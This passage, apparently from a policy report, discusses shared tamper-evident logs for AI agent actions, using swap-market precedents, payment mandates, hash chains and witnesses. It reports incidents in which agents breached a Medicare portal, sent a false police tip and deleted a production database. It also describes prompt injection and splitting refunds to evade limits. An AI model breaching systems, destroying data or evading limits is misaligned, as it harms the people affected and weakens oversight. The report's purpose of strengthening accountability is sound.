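| The manager approves, then the software sends $80 | Refund, $80 | Approved; refund, $80 | Complied |
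| The software sends $80 without approval | Refund, $80 | Refund, $80 | Violated |
| The software sends $80 and falsely records an approval | Refund, $80 | Approved; refund, $80 | Violated |

If the log does not record approvals, all three histories look the same. Adding an approval field distinguishes the second history but not the third. To rule out a false approval, the shop would need evidence that the software cannot create, such as a signature from the manager's own device.

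Different rules need different evidence. Wang gives the example of an agent that may use a dataset for research but must credit the source, delete its temporary files and not redistribute the data. The agent's final output cannot prove that the agent deleted the files. Compliance with the ban on redistribution is even harder to verify, because the lack of a recorded violation doesn't prove compliance unless the log covers every route by which the data could have left.

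If someone lists the possible histories, a computer can run the test by grouping those that produce the same log and flagging any group whose histories lead to different verdicts. Designers can see from each conflict what evidence is missing. This would find gaps before an incident with little effort, though Wang does not report trying it on a real system.

Whether a log passes depends on which histories the designers include. No log passes if they include histories in which every party forged its records, but even a weak log may pass if they assume the software is honest. Parties to a shared log would therefore have to agree on whom and what they trust before they could agree that the log is good enough.

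The Trade Information Warehouse's contracts partly avoid this problem. When a record is "Certain", the bank and the fund are bound by its terms, so they rarely have to reconstruct how they reached the deal. A similar agreement could settle which refund amount the shop and the payment company treat as final, but it could not make an unapproved refund an approved one.

### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents illustrate the cost of one-sided records. The descriptions of who could see what are partly inferred from how such systems usually work.

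In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could record the agent's instructions and actions, while the portal's operator could record only the requests that arrived. The operator might not have been able to tell from those requests that they came from an AI agent, or whose agent it was.

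A record is of little use if nobody examines it. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had the tip, which ended up marked as spam, but Anthropic held the evidence of where it came from. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed other unintended actions on real websites. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

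A shared log limited to willing members would not have helped in either case unless the Australian government and the Philadelphia police had joined. A simpler measure would be to attach an identifying code to every request an agent sends, so that a website's owner could report a problem to the right company. A separate program that the agent cannot bypass should add the code, because an agent that ignores other restrictions might also leave it out.

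The third incident, in April, involved a coding agent that deleted the production database that a company's live service depended on. A company usually notices such a loss quickly because its service stops working, but finding the cause is harder. A cloud host's log can show which credentials were used to send the deletion command, but not necessarily whether a person or an agent used them. The agent software's trace can show what command the model generated and whether anyone approved it. If the company stores that trace on the same system as the database, it may lose both.

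### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If someone asks the agent after an incident like this why it acted as it did, the model generates a new answer from the conversation so far. It normally has no stored record of the calculations that produced the deletion command. If the conversation shows that the database is gone and the user is angry, the model is likely to apologize and admit to a plausible mistake, whatever the actual cause.

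The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Asking an agent "Why did you ignore the rule about backups?" implies that it considered the rule and chose to ignore it. The model may answer as if this were true even if the software had cut the rule from its input to save space. Only a log of the input can show whether the rule was there.

Reasons that a model writes before acting are somewhat better evidence of why it acted than reasons it writes afterward, because the outcome cannot influence them. They may still be incomplete or misleading, since a model can write one reason while other parts of its input determine what it does. Sharif's format has optional fields for the agent's confidence and a hash of its reasoning. An auditor can use the hash to check that nobody changed the text later, but not that the text describes the real cause of the action.

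Investigators can test an explanation by changing the conditions. If the refund agent's explanation for the $80 is the shop's spending limit, they can raise the limit, run the same task many times in a test system and see whether the amount changes. They need many runs because a model can give different outputs for the same input. They also need the original messages, instructions, settings and model version. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the log includes the messages and instructions only if someone opted in to recording them before the incident.

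## How several parties could agree on one record of an agent's action

When a deployer keeps the only log of its agent's actions, everyone else has to trust that log. Swap traders avoid this by matching their separate submissions, and the same procedure could work for some agent actions. The matching procedure below is this report's own adaptation of the swap market's. The signed receipts and signed permissions that follow it come from published designs, except where noted.

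### One refund and three submissions

Suppose the furniture shop allows its service agent to refund up to $500. A customer returns an armchair and is owed $420, but the agent refunds $4,200 through the payment company. The $500 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, so no other software enforces it.

With a shared record, the shop, the model developer and the payment company would each submit what their own systems recorded. The codes and times in the table are invented.

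| Field | Shop | Model developer | Payment company | Can it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sent request at 14:02:07.31 | Finished output at 14:02:07.12 | Received request at 14:02:07.40 | Yes, within a tolerance |
| Request code | K9 | K9 | K9 | Yes |
| Credential | Refund key 41 | The shop's account with the developer | Refund key 41 | Yes, between shop and payment company |
| Amount | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,200 | Yes |
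| Request | Hash of the request it sent | Hash of the request the model wrote | Hash of the request it received | Yes, if all three use one format |
| Response | Refund P612 succeeded | Nothing yet | Refund P612 succeeded | Yes, between shop and payment company |
| Reason | Return of order F118, $420 owed | Text the model wrote before the request | None | No |
| Permission | Limit of $500, no manager's approval | The instructions it received, if it kept them | Key 41 may issue refunds | No |

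The model developer and the payment company have no direct contact, so the operator of the shared record would compare what the model wrote with what the shop's software received, and what the software sent with what the payment company received. If the model had written $420 and the software had added a zero, the shop's submission would show $420 received and $4,200 sent. Here the amount is $4,200 at every step, so the extra zero was already in the model's output.

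Since the firms' clocks differ, the operator could accept times up to a second apart and use the request code to link the entries. If a reply gets lost and the shop's software sends the request again with the same code, the payment company can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice.

Amounts are easy to match only if everyone uses the same unit. The documentation for one payment standard, discussed below, defines an agent's spending limit as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. A shop that copied the example's format would write its $500 limit as 500.00, which another firm's software might reject or read as $5.

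### Why reasons and permissions do not match

The payment company cannot check the shop's stated reason for the refund against its own records, because it received only an amount, an account and a valid key. The model developer may have the text the model wrote before making the request. But the shop has the same text, so a match would show only that neither firm had altered it, not that it gives the real cause of the refund.

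Agreeing on whether the agent had permission is harder still, because the shop sets the rule. If the shop and the developer both kept the model's input, they can compare copies to check whether the $500 limit was in the instructions when the model wrote the request. They cannot use that comparison to establish whether a manager had agreed to an exception over the phone, or whether the shop had told staff to ignore the limit during a sale.

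The shop could submit better evidence of its own rules. Permit.io's *Agent Audit Logs Need a Causal Commit Log, Not Just Tool Traces* proposes a record that lists the person who delegated the task, the agent, the exact version of the policy in force, the decision to allow or deny the action, and the outcome. Each entry also identifies the event that caused it. Permit.io sells software that makes and logs these allow-or-deny decisions, so it has an interest in the idea, but the fields are sensible. For the refund, they would show which policy the shop's software applied at 14:02, though the shop would still be the only source of that evidence.

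The operator could therefore store reasons and permissions next to the matched fields, as statements signed by one party, but keep them outside the agreed part of the record. The warehouse treats unmatched fields in old trades in much the same way.

### From alleged to reversed

The record of the refund could use two statuses, one for the facts and another for permission:

| When | What happens | Facts | Permission |
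|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14:02:08 | The payment company submits refund P612 | Alleged | Not stated |
| Monday, 14:02:09 | The shop's software submits matching fields | Agreed | Not stated |
| Tuesday, 09:15 | The shop's bookkeeper notices the amount and objects | Agreed | Disputed |
| Thursday, 16:30 | The customer sends back $3,780 | Agreed, with a linked reversal of $3,780 | Resolved |

The bookkeeper's objection on Tuesday doesn't change the first status, which records the shop's agreement that the money moved. With two statuses, the shop can deny that it authorised the refund but can't withdraw that agreement. Under the warehouse's rule on pending changes, the shop could suspend the record of any refund it later regretted.

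The reversal is a new entry, and the original entry stays in the record. The customer had $3,780 too much from Monday to Thursday, which may matter later, for instance if the shop overdrew its account on Wednesday. Together, the two entries leave the customer with the correct $420. If the customer has spent the money and refuses to repay it, the record remains both "agreed" and "disputed", and the parties have to argue about who bears the loss.

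An entry may also stay "alleged". If someone steals refund key 41 and uses it from another computer, the payment company will submit a refund that the shop's software has no record of requesting. The missing match would alert the shop, perhaps within minutes, but the entry would look the same if the shop's software had crashed before writing its log, so a person would have to find out which had happened.

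### A trade needs agreement, an action does not

When two firms confirm the record of a swap, they confirm the agreement that created it. A refund, however, takes effect once the payment company moves the money, whether or not the shop wanted it. The shop may not notice for weeks, and refusing to confirm the entry will not bring the money back.

A match therefore means less for an agent's action than for a trade. In the example, two computers submitted their versions within two seconds, and the facts were "agreed" 19 hours before anyone at the shop knew about the refund. Such a match can establish what one system sent and another received, but not whether the shop authorised the refund.

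An AI agent can hold a valid credential and still lack permission for a particular request. This is an old problem in computer security. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, connect it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person behind the request doesn't have. They argue that AI agents make it worse because the user who makes a request, the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the request may all be separate. They therefore want software to check permission at every tool call, instead of granting it once when the agent starts.

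To make such a check, the payment company would need to know the shop's limit before the refund request arrived. If the shop had registered a signed $500 limit in advance, both firms would hold the same rule, and a computcould compare the $4,200 request with it. Whether the refund was permitted would then be partly a factual question, and the two firms could match their answers. The new designs for agent payments work roughly this way, though their designers had purchases in mind rather than refunds.

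### Triple-entry accounting and the shared receipt

The shared signed receipt comes from work on electronic cash in the 1990s. Its best-known description is in *Triple Entry Accounting* (Grigg, 2024), a lightly revised version of a 2005 draft. In double-entry bookkeeping, a firm enters each transaction twice in its own books so that it can detect errors, but this doesn't keep its books consistent with another firm's. Grigg adds a third entry, a signed receipt, and every party holds an identical copy.

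In Grigg's example, Alice digitally signs an instruction to pay Bob and sends it to Ivan, who issues the electronic money and keeps the accounts. Ivan moves the money, signs a receipt that contains Alice's whole instruction, and sends it to both Alice and Bob. All three update their books from this receipt. If anyone changes a digit, the signatures no longer verify.

Enclosing Alice's signed instruction in the receipt protects her from Ivan. Grigg was especially worried about fraud by the staff of payment issuers, who could otherwise alter their own ledger and blame the customer. Ivan can't claim that Alice asked to pay $100 if she asked to pay $10, because the receipt he signed contains her signed instruction.

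Documents can be nested further, which Grigg compares to Russian dolls. A delivery note could contain the payment receipt, which could contain the invoice, which could contain the purchase order. The armchair refund could work the same way, though this application is this report's own reasoning. The developer would sign the model's output, the shop's software would enclose it in a signed refund request, and the payment company would enclose that request in its receipt. Anyone holding the receipt could then see $4,200 at each of the three steps.

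This would reduce the need for a central matching service. When the receipt arrived, the shop's software could immediately check that it contained the request the software had sent. The operator would only have to deal with missing or wrong receipts. Grigg acknowledges that missing receipts are the remaining weakness, and suggests that the parties share copies or use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

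A signed receipt for an agent's action establishes less than Grigg suggests when describing signed receipts as facts and ordinary accounts as the opinion of a firm's owner. By Grigg's own definition, a digital signature shows that a computer saw and marked some information at a certain time. When Alice decides to pay Bob and signs the instruction herself, her signature is also good evidence that she wanted to pay. The shop's software would sign any refund the model requested unless something stopped it, so its signature alone is not good evidence that the shop wanted to give the refund.

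It also matters who signs the record. *Building Bilateral Receipts for AI Agent Actions* (Shotwell), written by the developer of an open-source tool, describes receipts with two signatures, one authorising an action beforehand and another sealing the result afterwards. The word "bilateral" is misleading, since the same program, under the deployer's control, makes both signatures. The receipt can show that nobody changed the record after signing, but both signatures would still verify if the shop's program had recorded a $4,200 refund as $420. To prevent this, the payment company would have to sign the result.

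### How a payment mandate works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes close to Grigg's arrangement because several companies sign parts of one transaction. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Its central document is the mandate, a signed statement of what a user allows an agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and from which card or account.

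Each mandate can be "open" or "closed". An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase. Suppose a user wants a pair of limited-edition trainers for at most $200 and doesn't want to wait for them to come back into stock. The main steps are:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for the trainers and an open payment mandate with the $200 maximum.
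2. A screen that runs on ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows the user the terms. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. When the trainers are available, the merchant signs an offer with the item and the price, say $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's offer, which ties the payment to that purchase.
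5. The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment mandate with the $200 limit. If it complies, the company releases a payment code for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the items and price against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this purchase.
7. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt. The agent gets both, and the wallet also gets the one for the payment.

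If the user is present when the agent finds the trainers, the user can approve the exact purchase, so open mandates are unnecessary.

At $210, the purchase would fail at step 5. The wallet would refuse to release the code and would have to send back a signed receipt with an error. The receipt is evidence that the agent tried to exceed its limit and that the wallet stopped it. The wallet must also refuse if it can't interpret one of the conditions, though the merchant or wallet can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly.

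Companies other than the agent's provider can make these checks, and they must use conventional code. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. If a malicious shop page causes the agent to buy the wrong trainers, the open mandates at least limit the price, the merchants and the items.

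In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes to confirm that the two mandates and two receipts belong together. The merchant and the agent hold the half that shows what the user bought, while the wallet, the processor and sometimes the card network hold the half about the payment. This split protects privacy because the wallet doesn't need to see the shopping list, but it also means that only the agent's provider has both halves. The specification doesn't cover how long each party must keep its half, how to retrieve it or how to resolve the dispute. AP2's receipts, unlike Grigg's, contain only a hash of the mandate. If everyone deletes the mandate itself, the receipt can't show what the mandate permitted.

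The signatures do not guarantee that the user understood the mandate. The agent writes the terms that the user sees, so a user who meant to set a limit of $200 but approves $2,000 by mistake still creates a valid mandate for $2,000. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf after getting consent. Merchants then have to trust the provider, which has the most reason to hide its agent's mistakes.

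### Applying a mandate to the refund

The protocol defines mandates only for purchases, but it allows others to add new types. A refund mandate, proposed here, could let the shop's manager sign a rule that limits each refund to $500 and restricts it to the card the customer originally used. The payment company would check each refund request against the mandate.

The agent would still write $4,200, but the payment company would now reject the request and sign an error receipt. The customer would wait a little longer for the correct $420, and the shop would have nothing to recover. If the payment company overlooked the limit and paid, both firms would hold the signed mandate showing that the payment exceeded it.

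A limit on each refund is easy to get around. The agent, or someone manipulating it, could send eight refunds of $500 and one of $200, which also add up to $4,200. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. AP2 partly solves this for repeated payments with a budget that caps the total under one mandate. The shop's manager could similarly allow $2,000 of refunds a day, and the payment company would reject the fifth $500 refund. But the payment company would have to keep a running total, and if the shop used two payment companies, neither would see the other's total.

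Checking a refund against the mandate also won't catch a wrong amount below the limit. If the customer were owed $42 and the agent refunded $420, every check would pass. To catch the error, the payment company would need the order and the shop's returns policy, and a small shop might not have a written policy.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard announced a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It developed the scheme with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, which merchants, banks and consumers can all check. The record has up to three layers, with the lifetimes that the Legal Context Protocol website gives:

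| Layer | Who signs it | What it shows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card's issuer | That the user's key belongs to this card | About a year |
| Intent | The user | What the agent may buy, where and for how much | About 15 minutes if the user is present, otherwise 24 hours to 30 days |
| Action | The agent | What the agent did under that authority | Used only when the user is absent |

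The first layer is useful because a signature proves only that someone used a particular key, and the card issuer's statement connects that key to a customer whose identity the bank has presumably checked. The short lifetimes reduce the damage if someone steals the user's authorisation, but a month is a long time for an agent to make purchases without the user.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the one that proves it. The two overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed proof of consent. Verifiable Intent can also work with other payment protocols, so a bank might receive the same kind of evidence whichever protocol the agent used.

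Fourez calls the result a "shared source of truth", but it establishes less than the warehouse's binding record of what two firms owe each other. Verifiable Intent records what a user allowed and what an agent bought, but not whether the trainers arrived or fitted. AP2's documentation likewise treats mandates as evidence that a card network could weigh in a dispute, not as a record that overrides all others.

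### Adoption by late 2026

Google and Mastercard gave the two designs to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. One FIDO working group is developing specifications for payments by agents, and a new group covers how users delegate tasks to agents, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Both designs are still at an early stage: the project page for Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* labels it draft version 0.1, and AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies. Adyen, Checkout.com, Fiserv and Worldpay, which process payments for merchants, endorsed Verifiable Intent in Mastercard's announcement. Their statements show interest but don't include figures for how many purchases have used it.

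Agents are already buying things in large numbers. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that shopping was the most common use of Meta's agent Muse, which 10 million people in the US downloaded in 40 days, and that the average purchase was over $200. In July, Visa announced live purchases by agents. These reports are evidence of demand for agent purchases, but not of the use of shared records, because a company can let an agent pay without using AP2 or Verifiable Intent. A survey in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while 37% would let it authorise a payment.

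The same article describes a draft framework for card payments by agents, which may be the closest proposal to a central record. EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on the draft. One part, called Intent Services, would let the companies involved in a payment register what a consumer authorised, refer to it, retrieve it and manage it before, during and after the transaction. If EMVCo goes ahead, a bank and a merchant could look up the same authorisation instead of each relying on what the agent presents. The shared record would cover only permissions, so the parties would still have to match those permissions with what the agent did.

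Several competing standards are likely to coexist. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). The swap market had an easier start because most dealers already confirmed their trades through one matching service when the warehouse opened.

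Better formats won't help if nobody knows who is using them. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it is still an open question who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

### How many mismatches people would have to resolve

Purchases and refunds are a small share of what agents do. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol alone. A shared record of every call to such tools would soon become unmanageable. The estimate below is original, and its inputs are assumptions chosen to show the scale:

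unmatched calls per day = agents × calls per agent × share unmatched

If one million agents each made 200 calls a day and 1% of the calls were unmatched, there would be 2 million exceptions a day. Each day's exceptions would be 13 times the swap dealers' whole backlog of September 2005. If each exception took ten minutes, one person could resolve 48 in an eight-hour day, so the work would need almost 42,000 people.

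The computing would be manageable. The total of 200 million calls a day averages about 2,300 a second. Shotwell reports that the receipt program described above can authorise, seal and verify over 3,500 actions a second on an Apple computer. A real service would also need storage, network capacity and spare machines for busy hours, but staff would probably cost far more than computers.

The 1% figure could be too high or too low. EU repositories still fail to pair roughly a tenth of derivatives reports, but two firms that log the same computer message should do much better than two firms that each type up a trade. Software could also resolve many mismatches, such as those caused by an entry arriving a minute late. If it resolved 95% of them, people would still have 100,000 a day to investigate, which would take about 2,100 people.

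It would help more to match fewer actions:

| Actions to match | Assumed share of calls | Actions a day | Exceptions a day at 1% | Staff at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 100% | 200 million | 2 million | About 41,700 |
| Calls that change something | 20% | 40 million | 400,000 | About 8,300 |
| Changes at another organisation | 2% | 4 million | 40,000 | About 830 |
| Those over $100 or hard to undo | 0.1% | 200,000 | 2,000 | About 42 |

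### Which actions deserve matching

Most calls only read data. When the service agent looks up an order in the shop's own database, no second party has a record to compare, and an error usually does little harm unless it leads to an action, so the shop can keep such calls in its own log. Reads of sensitive data, however, belong with the actions that are hard to undo. If an agent downloads thousands of patient files from a hospital, the hospital can't take the information back, but a rule that covered only changes would miss the download because nothing in the database changed.

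Refunds, purchases, bookings and messages to outsiders are better candidates for a shared record. Two organisations already record them, they have few important fields, and an unnoticed error can cost one of the organisations money. Payments would be a sensible place to start, because firms agree on what an amount and an account are and already reconcile their books.

A threshold such as $100 creates an incentive to stay below it. The operator could counter this by adding up an agent's payments to the same account over a day, so that fifty refunds of $84 would count as $4,200. It could also match a random sample of the calls below the threshold. Sampling one in 1,000 would add about 200,000 calls and 2,000 exceptions a day, roughly doubling the work in the last row of the table. In return, the members would learn how often calls below the threshold go wrong.

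Matching records is not enough for actions that can't be undone. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, the company and its cloud host can agree within seconds on the time, the credential and the command, but the data will be gone. For such actions, the cloud host would have to check a signed permission before it carried out the command.

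## Who keeps the record and how others can check it

The shop, the model developer and the payment company could agree on every field of the $4,200 refund, but their agreement would be worth little if whoever stored the record could change it later. Swap traders run the same risk with the Trade Information Warehouse, and they accept it for reasons that have little to do with cryptography. (The comparisons with agents below are original reasoning, except where they come from a named source.)

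### Why swap traders accept DTCC's record

DTCC's *2025 Annual Report* describes the company as "user-owned and -governed", so the banks that depend on the warehouse have a say in how DTCC runs it. Individual users have less power. Under the terms that took effect in January 2021, DTCC can change the warehouse's procedures on ten business days' notice if the board of its subsidiary approves, and a fund that objects can only complain or leave.

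The warehouse also has no stake in the contracts it records. If its record shows that the bank owes the fund $3.6 million, DTCC neither pays nor receives the money. According to DTCC's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, two subsidiaries do take on such obligations as clearing houses for shares and for US government and mortgage bonds, but neither handles credit default swaps.

Regulators once supervised the warehouse directly. In March 2010 DTCC transferred it to a new subsidiary, the Warehouse Trust Company. DTCC said in a media statement that this company was a member bank of the Federal Reserve System, overseen by the New York Fed and New York State's banking department. The trust company was still issuing the warehouse's notices in November 2019, but by the end of 2020 Deriv/SERV, an ordinary limited liability company, was issuing them. In its accounts for 2025, DTCC names the supervisors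 of its securities depository and says that local regulators supervise its trade repositories, but it names no supervisor for the warehouse's processing of events and payments.

The users' own books are probably the best safeguard. DTCC sends each record to users that have direct computer links, and a departing user can download all its records with their statuses. If someone at DTCC changed the fund's contract from $6 million to $9 million, the bank and the fund would both have evidence of the original amount, and one of them would lose money from the change and have good reason to complain.

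### Which conditions would hold for agents

| Condition | Trade Information Warehouse | A shared store of agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Users own the operator | Yes | Possible for developers, deployers and payment companies, but not for most customers |
| The operator has no stake in disputes | Yes | Only if it is separate from the developer, the deployer and the tool provider |
| Regulators supervise the operator | Directly from 2010, less clearly now | Only if a law or a regulator provides for it |
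| Each party can check the record | Yes, both sides know the full terms | Partly, since each party sees only some of the messages |

An independent company could meet the first two conditions. It would be harder to give the parties the same ability to check the record. The payment company would notice if the operator changed the refund from $4,200 to $420. But if the operator deleted the shop's note that a manager had approved an exception, only the shop would know, and the other parties might suspect it of inventing the note.

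Two proposals to the IETF argue that the company running an agent should not be the only one to hold the evidence. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) proposes that an independent custodian hold the records, because the company can change its own logs. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) also require an independent auditing service. They write that an agent's own records may help with monitoring but cannot by themselves stop the agent from later denying an action to a third party.

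Independence is partly a matter of degree. A custodian that the shop selects and pays has a reason to keep the shop happy. The technical methods below reduce the need to trust the custodian but don't remove it.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash works as a fingerprint of a log entry. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

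Here eᵢ is the content of entry *i*, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $60, order F116 | None | 7c1 |
| 2 | Refund of $4,200, order F118 | 7c1 | e09 |
| 3 | Refund of $35, order F121 | e09 | 4ab |

If someone changes the second refund to $420, its fingerprint changes too, perhaps to b52. Entry 3 still contains e09, so the two fingerprints no longer match.

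The operator could repair the chain by recalculating the fingerprints of entry 3 and every entry after it. A hash chain is therefore useful only if someone else has kept one of the original fingerprints. If the payment company saved 4ab on the day of the refund, the operator can't produce an altered history that leads to 4ab without breaking the hash function, which is practically impossible if the function is a modern one.

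The end of the chain needs separate protection because no later entry links back to it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a log in which an organisation signs each entry and links it to the one before. Their software detected every kind of edit they tried but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. They also acknowledge that anyone with the organisation's signing key could forge an entire history.

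### Proving that a log contains an entry

To check one entry in a hash chain against a saved fingerprint, a reader needs every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry in the tree.

Suppose a log has eight entries and the armchair refund is the third. To prove that the refund is in the log, the operator gives the customer the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The customer's software hashes the refund, combines the result with those three hashes in the right order, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

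A proof for a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash. The sizes below assume 32-byte hashes, as in SHA-256.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

The million agents in the earlier estimate made 200 million calls a day, or 73 billion a year. A proof for one of those calls would need 37 hashes, still little more than a kilobyte. The operator can also give a similarly short proof that today's tree contains yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones added only at the end.

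### What a tamper-evident log misses

Hash chains and Merkle trees detect changes to entries already in the log, but they can't show that the operator entered every event. If the shop's software sends a refund without reporting it to the recorder, the log will be consistent but incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) states that completeness is not a goal of its design. It suggests that special hardware could prove that an agent's requests pass through an unmodified recorder, but leaves this to future work.

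A false entry also gets the same protection as a true one. As with signed receipts, if the shop's software logged the $4,200 refund as $420, only the payment company's separate record would reveal the mistake.

The operator could keep two logs and show each firm a different one, which computer scientists call equivocation. For example, the shop could see a version in which a manager approved the refund, while the payment company sees a version without the approval. Each version would have a valid chain and root, so neither firm would notice unless they compared roots.

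### Independent witnesses

A witness is an outside organisation that compares roots on everyone's behalf. Whenever the operator publishes a new root, the witness checks that the new tree extends the last one it saw, then signs the root. Readers accept a root only if it has enough witnesses' signatures.

The more signatures readers require, the more witnesses must collude with the operator to deceive them. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, the operator needs eight signatures to show two groups of readers different roots, so at least three witnesses must cheat by signing both versions. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. In general, if readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses have to cheat.

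Witnesses of this kind see only hashes, which makes their work cheap but means they can't judge whether an entry is true. PeerReview, a design that Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, gives witnesses more to do. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each computer logs every message it sends or receives in a hash chain.
2. It attaches a signed copy of its latest fingerprint to each message, and the recipient returns a signed acknowledgement.
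3. The recipient passes the signed fingerprint to the computers that act as the sender's witnesses.
4. The witnesses fetch the sender's log and check that it fits all the signed fingerprints. Two that cannot belong to one chain prove that the sender kept two versions.
5. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a correct copy of the sender's software and check that it produces the logged outputs.

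If each computer has at least one honest witness, PeerReview eventually exposes a computer that misbehaves towards an honest one, or marks it as suspect if it does not answer. PeerReview never produces proof against a computer that followed the rules.

The exchange of signed fingerprints would suit agents well. If the payment company held the shop's signed fingerprint for request K9, the shop could not later present a log without that request. Rerunning the software is harder, because PeerReview assumes that the same inputs always give the same outputs, which is often untrue of AI models. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) could rerun a model exactly only by fixing its version and settings and processing one request at a time. Processing several requests together changed how the computer rounded numbers, which altered the results. With a developer-hosted model, they can only repeat the run many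 times and report how often the behaviour recurs.

### The precedent of web certificates

The largest public system of tamper-evident logs protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, vouching that the site is genuine. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees.

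A log immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically a day. Chrome and other major browsers reject certificates that lack such promises, and Chrome requires them from logs with different operators. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

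The browsers' rule makes it hard to leave a certificate out of the logs, because an unlogged certificate is useless to an attacker. A payment company could apply the same rule to agents by rejecting any refund request that lacks a signed promise from the shared log. The shop's software could then no longer skip the log, by accident or on purpose. However, refunds would stop whenever the log was down, unless the shop could use a second log. The rule would also depend on the payment company turning away business from shops that had not joined.

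Certificate logs work partly because website owners have a strong reason to watch them. A customer is unlikely to monitor a log for refunds, so the shop or a service acting for customers would have to do it. Certificates are also public, but most refunds are private and could go into a public log only as hashes.

### One central store

*Audita* is the closest published design to a warehouse for agents, though Du and Chen intend it for fleets of robots. Every message between agents goes to one recorder. Each message is signed and lists its author, the earlier messages it responds to and the effect the author intends. At regular intervals, the recorder seals the new messages under a Merkle root, and the robot maker, software provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator all receive the same root.

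The links between messages expose some deletions. In the armchair example, the payment company's receipt would refer to the shop's request, which would refer to the model's output. If someone deleted the request, the receipt would still refer to it, and the software would mark the request as missing. A message that no other message refers to could still disappear unnoticed before the recorder sealed it.

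Du and Chen assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages and that nobody steals a signing key. The first assumption would often fail in a shop, where a manager may approve a refund by phone. Their tests measure how well the software assigns responsibility for failures in maths problems and simulated robot accidents. The tests don't show whether rival companies would accept a single recorder or whether that recorder could handle their traffic.

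A central store makes entries easy to match and search, but its sole operator can delay or refuse entries or go offline, and witnesses can't prevent this.

### Separate logs that refer to each other

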